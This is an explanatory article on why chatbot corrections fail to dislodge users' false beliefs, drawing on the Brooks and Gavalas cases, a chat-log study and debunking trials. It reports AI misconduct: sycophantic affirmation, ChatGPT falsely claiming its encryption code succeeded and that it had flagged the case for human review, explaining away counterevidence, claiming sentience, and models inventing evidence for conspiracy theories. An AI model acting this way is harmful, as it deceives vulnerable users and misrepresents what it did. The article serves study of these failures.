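# Why a chatbot's truthful corrections often fail to change a user's false belief in a long conversation

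## What is a chatbot's correction, and in what ways can it fail?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini is a program that converses in writing or speech. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use chatbots for recipes and office work, and also to talk through ideas about mathematics, their own lives or the nature of reality. When one of these ideas is false, the chatbot can tell the user so, but the user may go on believing it. The cases that have drawn the most attention come from very long conversations in which the same chatbot had also agreed with the user and praised them.

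A *correction* is a truthful statement by the chatbot that contradicts a false belief the user holds. Suppose a user thinks they have found a formula that breaks the encryption banks rely on. "Your formula does not break encryption" is a correction. "Experts may take some convincing" and advice to get some sleep are not corrections, because neither contradicts the belief. Corrections belong to a wider class called *grounding statements*, which are truthful statements that tie the conversation back to checkable facts, such as "I am an AI" or "I have not tested this". Whether a grounding statement is also a correction depends on what the user believes. "I am an AI" corrects a user who thinks a person is typing the replies, but not one who knows they are talking to an AI and believes it is conscious. An *affirmation* is a reply that endorses the user's claim or praises the user for it.

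A *turn* is one message from either the user or the chatbot. The model writes each reply by continuing the text of the conversation so far, called the *context*, and does not store a verdict on the user's theory between turns. Forty turns of enthusiasm are therefore part of the text it continues. Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares chatbots to improvising actors adding to a scene. Her comparison appears in *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, DT Next's licensed copy of an August 2025 New York Times report. Since February 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to draw on a user's earlier chats, so a new conversation does not necessarily start from nothing.

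*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Training is part of the cause. Developers have people rate a model's replies, then adjust the model to make the kinds of replies they rated highly more likely. Even if nobody asks for flattery, a slight preference among raters for replies that open with praise makes praise more common, whether or not the user has earned it. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, gives this explanation in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, and Toner gives it too. Both were talking to reporters, and neither quantified how much of the problem comes from ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reversed an update within days because users complained about how obsequious the chatbot had become.

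A *delusional spiral* is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build up confidence in an implausible belief. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes how one usually develops. A person brings up a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea, the model encourages it and sometimes helps develop it, and the exchange escalates without the pushback a friend or therapist would normally give. The term refers to the conversation and is not a diagnosis of the user.

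### Four kinds of failure

When a user comes out of a conversation still believing something false, at least four different things may have happened:

- The chatbot never made the correction, or hedged it until nothing was left.
- The chatbot made the correction and then withdrew it, either in so many words or by carrying on as if the correction had never appeared.
- The chatbot made the correction and kept to it, and the user did not believe it.
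- The user believed the correction for a while, and then the old belief came back.

These failures need different remedies, because making a model more truthful addresses cases where it gives no correction but may do nothing for a user who reads a correction and rejects it.

A transcript shows whether a correction is missing or whether the chatbot withdrew it, but it is poor evidence of whether the user disbelieved the correction or whether its effect faded. A user may type "you're right" just to humour the chatbot, or carry on with the story while only playing along. To detect disbelief or fading, someone has to ask the user what they believe, ideally before the correction, straight after it and again some weeks later. This is almost never done in real conversations, which limits what can be proved from the cases below.

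### Allan Brooks

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living on the outskirts of Toronto, spent about 300 hours over 21 days in conversation with ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reconstructed what happened for The New York Times from a full export of his chats, in which Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

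Brooks had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for everyday questions, such as whether his dog would die from eating shepherd's pie (Michigan Public, 2026). The answers had always seemed right to him, and his trust had grown. On May 6 his eight-year-old son showed him a video about memorising 300 digits of pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms. The conversation moved to number theory and physics. Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful". Toner, who reviewed the transcript, says the replies had been fairly straightforward and accurate until this point, when they became flattering.

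Brooks had doubts from the first night. He had not finished high school, and ChatGPT was calling his vague idea about time and numbers revolutionary. Around midnight, eight hours after the first question about pi, he asked for an honest opinion. According to Futurism, he wrote, "Do I sound crazy, or [like] someone who is delusional?" ChatGPT replied that he didn't, not even remotely, and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

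Over the next days the idea came to be called "chronoarithmics" and the chatbot "Lawrence". When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT first wrote real programs to attack standard encryption. It made little headway and then falsely reported success, but Brooks lacked the training to notice that the report was false. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom the reporters consulted, was not swayed by the formulas or the programs. He saw precise technical terms being blurred with their informal meanings, which he called a red flag.

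If the encryption result had been true, it would have been an emergency, and ChatGPT told Brooks to warn people. He wrote to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. Only one person replied, a mathematician at a federal agency who asked for proof. The lack of replies was fairly good evidence against the discovery, but ChatGPT told Brooks that people weren't responding because the findings were so serious. It added that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

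Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, by the reporters' count, and it reassured him each time. Near the end he asked whether the whole thing might have been a hallucination, and ChatGPT replied that the work was sound. He then described the project to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which he used for work. Gemini put the chances that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks was stunned and took this answer back to ChatGPT, which conceded after a long back-and-forth that the discovery was not real.

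The Brooks case is mainly an example of a missing correction. He asked for the truth dozens of times, and nothing in the record suggests that he would have rejected it. The only constant warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes was a line of fine print under every conversation. Gemini, the first chatbot to contradict him plainly, helped change his mind, though weeks of silence from the experts had already made him uneasy.

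The reporters ran a small test to see why Gemini, and not ChatGPT, had ended Brooks's false belief. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts of the conversation and had each write the next reply. Both carried on much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. The report in DT Next concludes that Gemini could change his mind because it was given the whole fantastical story in a single first message. That seems the likeliest explanation to me, but the test was informal. It used only a handful of excerpts, each under 20 messages long, and Brooks may have used a different version of Gemini at work.

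 The fresh start remains the likeliest explanation, and the test supports it without settling it.

ChatGPT kept making false claims after Brooks's belief collapsed. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines the same million-word transcript, with Brooks's permission. When Brooks said that OpenAI needed to know what had happened, ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. It later said that it had submitted several critical flags and that human reviewers would look at the case. These claims were false, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can neither trigger a human review nor see whether an automatic flag exists. ChatGPT again omitted the grounding statement, which here would have been "I cannot send reports to OpenAI." Adler also reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcript,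 so the problem was detectable from the text.

Specialists disagree about Brooks's state of mind. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. The therapist Brooks began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

### Jonathan Gavalas

We can learn little from Brooks's transcript about what happens when a chatbot repeatedly states the truth. Google says Gemini did this with Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide in early October 2025, about two months after he first talked with the chatbot. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google in federal court in California on March 4, 2026.

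In his lawsuit, the father alleges that Gemini drew his son into a delusion in which the chatbot was his wife, sent him on real-world missions to obtain a robotic body for it, and eventually encouraged his death. The complaint, as quoted in Fortune (2026), also alleges that there were "no safeguards at all". According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026), the case was at an early stage in April 2026 and Google had not yet filed an answer.

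Google writes in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. Google doesn't give the number of times or quote Gemini's messages.

Chat transcripts provide a partial check on both sides' accounts. Julie Jargon of The Wall Street Journal reviewed them for a report that To Vima also published. She found that Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a large language model engaged in fictitious role play, and sometimes tried to end the conversation, but the scenario resumed. Gulf News' *‘My Love, My King’* similarly reports that Gavalas repeatedly steered the exchange back into the story and that the chatbot often followed.

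According to these accounts, Gemini did tell the truth, but it then undercut its reminder that this was role play by going back to the role. That withdrew the correction in practice, without Gemini having to write "I was wrong to call this role play".

A truthful statement corrects a false belief only if it contradicts that belief. A hotline referral may be the most urgent thing a chatbot can offer, but it doesn't contradict any belief about the chatbot. "I am an AI" may not have contradicted much either, since the story already cast Gemini as an AI in need of a body. The reminder that the whole scenario was fiction, which the Journal's report describes, did contradict the story. The published accounts don't show whether Gavalas believed the reminder at the time, even briefly, so his case may also include disbelief or fading.

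### The logs of 19 users

Two cases are too few to show what is typical, even of conversations that go badly. The largest body of direct evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a study of 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users. The study's preprint, which lists the authors in a different order (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), describes the methods in detail.

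The researchers recruited people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, partly through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and partly through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. They left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, so it can't show whether these conversations contained more flattery than other people's. Some participants had also appeared in press reports, so the logs and the published cases are not fully independent evidence. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, and 11.8% were with GPT-5.

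The researchers read logs and drew up 28 codes, each for one behaviour by the user or the chatbot. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted every message, given the three messages before it. To check the results, three people judged each of 560 messages, 20 per code, without seeing the model's label. The model's labels matched the human majority 77.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.566. Agreement among the humans was only slightly higher, at 0.613 on a related measure.

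The errors ran mostly in one direction. In the hand-checked messages the model applied a code 299 times, and the human majority confirmed 183 of these; it missed only 8. The reported rates therefore probably run high, and some codes are much shakier than others. The preprint's figures for six of the chatbot codes show how much:

| What the chatbot's message does | Average share of chatbot messages | Labels that the human majority confirmed |
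|---|---|---|
| Praises or endorses the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribes grand significance to the user or the ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restates what the user wrote | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorses a delusional idea | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Dismisses counterevidence | 2.7% | no labels to check |

Moore and colleagues report sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages, counting all six sycophancy codes together. (The preprint's introduction gives "more than 80%", but its chart agrees with the lower figure.) Both versions of the paper also call restating the user's words the most common form of sycophancy, but in the preprint's counts, praise and endorsement are far more common. The code for praise and endorsement is the closest to affirmation, and it performed reasonably well in the hand check.

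The sentience figure is the most reliable in the table and is directly relevant to grounding statements. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. If it also said that it was only a program, the user could choose which statement to believe. One participant asked for a text that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, received one, and pasted it into conversation after conversation. A user who does this is unlikely to treat a safety message as information.

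Dismissal of counterevidence would be the most informative behaviour here, but its figures are the least reliable. The model applied the code to 6,145 messages. People checked 20 messages, and the majority found no instance in them. The model's final, stricter threshold marked none either, so the check can't establish whether the 2.7% is right. Moore and colleagues note that some messages the model had picked out lacked any explicit comparison with other evidence. The behaviour does occur, though. In one log that the researchers read and summarised, the user brought articles and accounts from acquaintances as evidence that the chatbot was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having uncovered something. ChatGPT explained away the experts' silence in the Brooks case in much the same way.

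The researchers also tested which kinds of message precede longer conversations. For each code, they regressed the logarithm of the number of remaining messages on whether the current message had that code, adjusting for how far along the conversation was. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also continued longer after the chatbot claimed sentience, overstated its abilities or ascribed grand significance to the user.

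These are correlations, so romantic talk may keep people in a conversation, or people who are already deeply attached may both talk longer and draw out more romantic replies. The regression does not adjust for stable differences between users, so a few very attached people with very long chats could produce much of the pattern. A companion paper uses a statistical model to test which party drives the other. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people about how such episodes felt to them.

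None of the study's 28 codes covers corrections, so we don't know how often a chatbot told one of the 19 users that the faster-than-light drive would not work or that the new mathematics was empty. The closest codes are for discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence. When users voiced violent thoughts, which happened in 82 messages, the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%, though the labels behind both figures did poorly in the hand check. The logs contain a great deal of affirmation, but we can't tell from them whether chatbots rarely corrected users or whether users didn't believe the corrections.

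## Can facts from a chatbot change a false belief at all?

Researchers can test whether people believe a correction by running an experiment that measures their beliefs before and after the conversation, which chat logs can't show. The best-known of these experiments deal with belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought evidence could hardly change. According to one influential account, people believe these theories because they satisfy a need, such as a need for certainty or control, so facts would do little to change their minds.

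### The 2024 trial

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested that account in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain what convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Anyone who rated it below 50 left the study. In the first of two experiments, a random 60% of the remaining participants then discussed the theory with the model, while the other 40% (the control group) discussed a neutral topic with it. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

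The model received the participant's explanation as its opening message, along with the rating and instructions to persuade the person that the theory was wrong. It could therefore address the specific evidence that person found convincing. Someone who pointed to the way a building collapsed would get a response about that collapse rather than a general lecture on conspiracy theories.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The treated groups' belief fell by about a fifth, while the control groups' hardly changed. The researchers contacted the participants in the first experiment after ten days and again after two months, and found no significant rebound. Even if the 14% who didn't respond had all gone back to their old belief, the average effect would still have been 12.7 points. This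 lasting effect is the most surprising part of the result, because false information often continues to shape people's reasoning after a correction (the continued influence effect).

Despite this fall of a fifth, most treated participants in the first experiment did not come to doubt their belief. Only 27.4% ended below the midpoint of the scale. A user whose confidence in a mathematical discovery drops from 85 to 68 may well keep writing to security agencies about it.

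The effect was also smaller for people who cared more about the theory. Among those who gave it the highest rating for importance to their worldview, the estimate was 5.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4, which barely excludes zero. Someone who believes they have founded a new branch of mathematics, or that a chatbot is their wife, presumably has more at stake than most participants did.

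In 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning about the data to the trial's paper. Phelan summarises the problem in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Costello and colleagues had discovered that their published analysis did not apply the screening rules as the article described them, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The corrected files they posted in September 2026 have 2,044 believers in the main analyses, compared with 2,190 in the original abstract. The headline findings are still a fall of about 20% and persistence at two months. The more detailed figures above come from the original manuscript, so some may change slightly.

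### Replications

The finding has support beyond that dataset. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced it in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. In Rabb, Levontin and colleagues' *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, the original researchers and others applied the method to antisemitic conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* applied it to a breaking story, the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, with 789 US adults in the days after the attack.

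A separate team in the Netherlands and Germany found a smaller effect in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). They recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had them discuss a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model. The final sample was 554 people. Those who knew they were talking to an AI lost 7.1 points of confidence in the theory over three rounds, while the control group gained 0.8. About 12% moved from belief to scepticism, compared with fewer than 1% of the controls.

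Ballot and colleagues had expected a smaller effect than in the 2024 trial, because health is more personal than most of the topics discussed in that trial. The most common of those was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, at 15%. Their explanation fits the 2024 trial's finding that the effect was weaker among people who cared most about their theory, although the two studies also used different models and participants.

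*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested both conspiracy theories and other beliefs that most experts would reject, such as pseudoscientific claims. About half of the 955 participants named a conspiracy theory, and the rest named one of the other beliefs. After two rounds with GPT-4o, confidence had fallen by 10 points for the conspiracy theories but only 5 for the other beliefs. These are before-and-after differences, because the study had no group that discussed a neutral topic. The lower figure may be the better guide to a case like Brooks's, since his belief was mainly about mathematics.

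### What did the work

In *Just the facts* (2025), the original researchers tested eight versions of the dialogue with 1,297 people to find out which part of the conversation mattered. Belief still fell when participants knew in advance that the AI aimed to change their minds, when the researchers asked them to debate it, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect vanished only in the version where the AI had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

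"Your formula does not break encryption" contradicts the belief but gives no reason, whereas the successful dialogues also dealt with the grounds for the belief. Results from the version without counterevidence suggest that a chatbot that repeats "this isn't real" without explaining why will get little of the effect seen in these trials, though that version wasn't quite a test of bare contradiction, since the model could still use other kinds of persuasion. Press accounts describe Gemini reminding Jonathan Gavalas what it was, but they don't describe it addressing his reasons for believing otherwise.

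Boissin and colleagues tested whether people listened only because they were talking to a machine, which had no side to take and couldn't make them feel embarrassed about being wrong. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and found no significant difference between the groups. In the expert group, 45% later described the speaker in terms that clearly implied a human, and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

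Ballot and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who believed they were debating a human (a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker) lost nearly twice as much confidence in their belief as people who knew they were debating an AI. The researchers suggest that people have become warier of chatbots, especially about health. They also acknowledge that their exclusions may have enlarged the difference. They removed 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human but applied no comparable filter to the AI group, which would matter if suspicious people are harder to persuade. The facts had an effect in both groups, so the effect does not depend on people believing that the speaker is a machine.

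The largest study of chatbot persuasion also suggests that facts persuade people, though it concerns political opinions and not false beliefs. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes. The fuller preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compares eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values, and a plain instruction to be persuasive. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction.

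Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is only a correlation, because the number of claims was not randomly assigned. The advantage of the factual strategy is causal, since they assigned strategies at random. Talking with the model also shifted opinion 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

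One of their results casts some doubt on the idea that the 2024 dialogues worked because they were tailored. Giving the model information about the person, in some versions including the person's own written reasons for their opinion, added less than half a point on average. A model may pick up most of what it needs from the conversation itself. Or tailoring may matter more for a conspiracy theory, where believers rely on odd and specific evidence, than for an opinion about housing policy.

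The effects also faded more than in the conspiracy trial, with between 36% and 42% of the shift remaining after a month. This may be because people constantly encounter arguments on both sides of political issues, but no single study has compared political and conspiracy beliefs.

When told to rely on information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The errors don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion seems to depend on the number of claims that look like evidence, and a participant can't check 25 of them in a nine-minute chat.

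### The same method in the service of a falsehood

If people respond to apparent evidence, a chatbot should also be able to talk them into a false belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether truth has an advantage. The 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. Half were randomly assigned to talk to a model that argued for the theory, and half to one that argued against it. Except in the third experiment, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

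| Model | Average change in belief when it argued for the theory | Average change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, there was no statistically significant difference between the average effects of arguing for and against a person's theory. Endorsement tended to shift many people a little, but counterevidence more often changed someone's mind outright. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

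Participants preferred the model that agreed with their suspicions. In the first experiment, they rated it as more collaborative, its arguments as stronger and its information as newer, and their trust in AI rose more. They rated the two versions as equally unbiased.

Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of arguing for the theory by about two-thirds but barely changed the effect of arguing against it. This was partly because, in about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory, it made no real attempt and often ended up arguing against it while laying out the facts. Belief in the theory still rose by 4.6 points on average. A model can pick out true but suggestive details and omit the context, so a user can come away with a firmer false belief from a chatbot that has said hardly anything false.

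GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, mostly refused to promote the theories as instructed and usually argued against them instead. Belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Developers can therefore have considerable influence over whether a model gives a correction at all, even when it is instructed to promote the false belief.

In the same experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After they heard the case against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After they heard the case for it from Claude, Gemini or Grok, private belief rose a lot, but the share who would post in its favour rose by less than 9 points, and the rise was not statistically significant for any of the three. People can evidently become more convinced of something without being ready to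 say so in public, which is another reason not to infer belief from what someone writes.

### Correction after endorsement

For ethical reasons, all participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory received a correction before they left. They first read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they had understood it. They then talked with a new instance of GPT-4o, which rebutted the false claims one by one. This instance was given the whole earlier conversation, including the instructions to persuade.

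In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before any conversation. With the standard GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour started at 49%, rose to 99% after the model endorsed the claim, and finished at 10%.

This is the closest these trials come to the case of a user whose chatbot has agreed with them and then tells them the truth. The result is somewhat encouraging, since a recent false belief could still be changed after a chatbot had strengthened it. But the participants were unsure at the start, and the chatbot had endorsed the belief for only minutes. Participants rated their belief straight after the correction, so we don't know how much of the change lasted. We also can't separate the effect of the rebuttals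 from that of the notice, which told them why they should disregard the first conversation.

A chatbot that starts disagreeing with the user on the two-hundredth turn usually doesn't offer such an explanation. It is also still responding to a conversation that includes its own earlier agreement. The debriefing is more like Brooks taking his story to Gemini, which had not helped build it.

Costello and colleagues pooled the four experiments and found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Someone deep in a delusional spiral is likely to both trust AI and use it often. The experiments don't show which would matter more after weeks of conversation.

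### One corrected belief and the next one

A delusional spiral usually involves more than one claim, as Brooks's did, so it would help if correcting one claim made people better at judging the next.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, looked for this kind of learning in 67 people over a month. In each of three phases, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, then discussed each item for up to nine rounds with GPT-4o, which could search the web. It argued against wrong judgments and supported correct ones. The researchers had removed beforehand the items that GPT-4o got wrong, so its advice was unusually reliable. After the discussions, participants judged new items alone.

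People's accuracy rose by 21% on average when the AI helped them. But when they judged the new items without it, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than in week 0, mostly because they missed more of the fakes. The researchers suspect that people had come to rely on the AI instead of learning to judge for themselves.

That decline is uncertain because the sample was small and each person judged only four new items per session. The tests that participants took alone before talking to the AI also showed no significant change over the month, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of skill. It is better supported that a month of accurate corrections produced no detectable improvement. If the same is true of delusional spirals, which nobody has checked, a chatbot would have to correct each new claim as it came up.

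### How the trials differ from a long private conversation

Researchers have tested some of the differences between these trials and conversations like Brooks's, but not the ones that matter most:

- The trials are short. The conspiracy and politics conversations typically took between five and ten minutes, a tiny fraction of the time Brooks spent with ChatGPT. None of the trials compared a correction early in a long conversation with the same correction late in one. Rani and colleagues covered a month, but with a new set of news items each time.
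- They concern one topic, which the participant sets out at the start. The 2024 trial did check for wider effects and found that belief in other conspiracy theories, which nobody had discussed, fell by about 3 points.
- The chatbot contradicts the belief from its first reply and has never endorsed it. The 2026 debriefings tested a correction after a few minutes of endorsement, from a fresh copy of a model and with a notice attached. They did not test one from the same chatbot in the same conversation, or after weeks of praise and the trust that can build up over them.
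- The chatbot has orders to dispute the belief. *Just the facts* shows that it doesn't need to push, since plain factual information worked too. But somebody still set it that task, and a user's everyday chatbot has no such assignment.
- The belief is usually a well-known one, with a large public record of evidence against it. A private theory that user and chatbot invented last week has no such record, so the chatbot would have to work out the objections itself. None of these trials used beliefs of that kind.
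- Most participants have less at stake. The 2024 trial measured this and found a weaker effect among people who called their theory very important, but it did not include anyone who had built their life around a belief for weeks with a chatbot's encouragement.
- Participants are volunteers who have agreed to a discussion and mostly see it through. At home, a user can change the subject, close the window, or steer the chatbot back into the story, as Gavalas reportedly did. Hackenburg and colleagues note that it is unclear how long people would keep up such demanding conversations outside a survey.

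## Why can a false belief outlast a correction the person has understood?

People can keep relying on a false claim even when they have understood its correction and remember it. This is called the continued influence effect, and it is why the lasting result of the 2024 conspiracy trial was surprising. In most experiments on the effect, people read a short account of an event, and the correction comes from a police officer or a fact-checker rather than a chatbot. The readers usually have no personal stake in the false claim.

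### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment uses a story about a fire in a stationery warehouse. Two British researchers, Wilkes and Leatherbarrow, used the story in 1988, and Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert of the University of Michigan made it famous with *Sources of the continued influence effect* (1994). Johnson and Seifert describe experiments of this design in detail in two earlier conference papers.

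In *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), Johnson and Seifert gave 64 students a booklet of 13 short messages, one to a page, and told them not to turn back. The messages describe a serious fire, which the fire captain says was caused by a short circuit in a closet. In the fifth message, a police investigator has heard that the closet held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Later messages mention features of the fire that paint and gas would explain, such as explosions and toxic fumes. One group read immediately after the fifth message that the closet had been empty. Another group read this correction as the twelfth message. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

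The students then wrote down what they remembered, did an unrelated task for ten minutes and answered a questionnaire. Ten questions were about facts in the messages. Another ten required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The last two tested whether the students had noticed any correction.

Students who read about the paint and gas made an average of 4.0 inferences based on carelessly stored materials if the correction came immediately, and 3.5 if it came late. The control group averaged 1.3. Yet 91% of the students corrected immediately and all of those corrected late remembered the correction, and the pattern was the same when the researchers excluded those who didn't remember it. A student could report that the closet was empty and still blame the explosions on gas cylinders.

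At least some of a false claim's influence must arise after the correction. Psychologists had mostly attributed the influence to conclusions that people drew before the correction and did not fully undo. But the students who read the correction immediately had hardly any time to draw conclusions first, and they drew just as many from the false claim as those who read it later. A student who then reads about explosions may look for a cause and go back to the gas cylinders.

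In Johnson and Seifert's *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), a further experiment with 61 students tested whether just having paint and gas in mind was enough to make people infer that flammable materials were involved in the fire. Some students read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas and that the closet was empty. Most of them remembered what the shop sold when asked, but they made an average of only 1.1 inferences about flammable materials, compared with 3.4 among students who had read that the closet held paint and gas and then read the correction. The false claim kept its influence because it explained the fire.

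The wording of the questions also mattered. When the researchers asked directly what caused the fire, only 13% of all the students blamed the paint and gas, although 64.5% had referred to them somewhere as if they were real. A chatbot user might say "no, I suppose the theory is wrong" and still plan the next day around it.

### Why another cause helps

A second experiment in the 1993 paper, with 81 students, compared a plain correction with one followed by another explanation. After the correction, some students read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums.

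| What the students read | Inferences blaming paint and gas | Inferences blaming arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Empty closet from the start, and signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

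The plain correction had almost no effect on the students' inferences. When the correction offered arson as a replacement explanation, inferences about paint and gas fell nearly to the level of the group that had never read about them. Better memory for the correction can't explain this drop, because only 75% of the arson group recalled it, compared with 95% of those who read the plain correction.

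The replacement didn't erase the false claim, though. Students who had read both explanations for the fire still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as those who had read no correction.

These were small experiments on students at one university, and the effect may be weaker than they suggest. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false*, repeated the basic comparison online with 44 French speakers, who divided points among possible answers. Those who had read the false claim and its correction gave 21.7 of 60 points to answers based on the claim, while the control group, which had never read the claim, gave them 15.8. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), less than half the 1.52 in the original. An earlier attempt by other researchers found no difference between the groups, possibly because the control group's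 text also mentioned paint and gas.

### Two accounts of the effect

*The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction*, a 2022 review by Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, describes two main accounts. Both start from the observation that a correction doesn't overwrite the false claim in memory but is stored alongside it.

In the *integration account*, the failure occurs when the person takes in the correction. A reader of the fire story has already linked the gas cylinders to the explosions and the fumes. To revise that explanation, the reader has to notice that the correction conflicts with it, consider both together and combine them into a new version of events. If this doesn't happen, the reader remembers "the closet was empty" as an isolated fact and still links the gas to the explosions.

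In the *selective-retrieval account*, the failure happens later, when the person uses the memory. The person may have stored the correction as a sort of "false" tag on the claim. A question about explosions then brings gas cylinders to mind, because they are familiar and fit the question. Recalling the tag takes more effort, and the claim can come to mind without it. On this account, people are most at risk of relying on the false claim when they answer quickly or when some time has passed since the correction.

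The main evidence for the integration account is that corrections work better when an intervention helps people notice the conflict and hold both versions in mind. One study also found a larger effect in people with a smaller working memory, the short-term store used in reasoning, but a later study did not.

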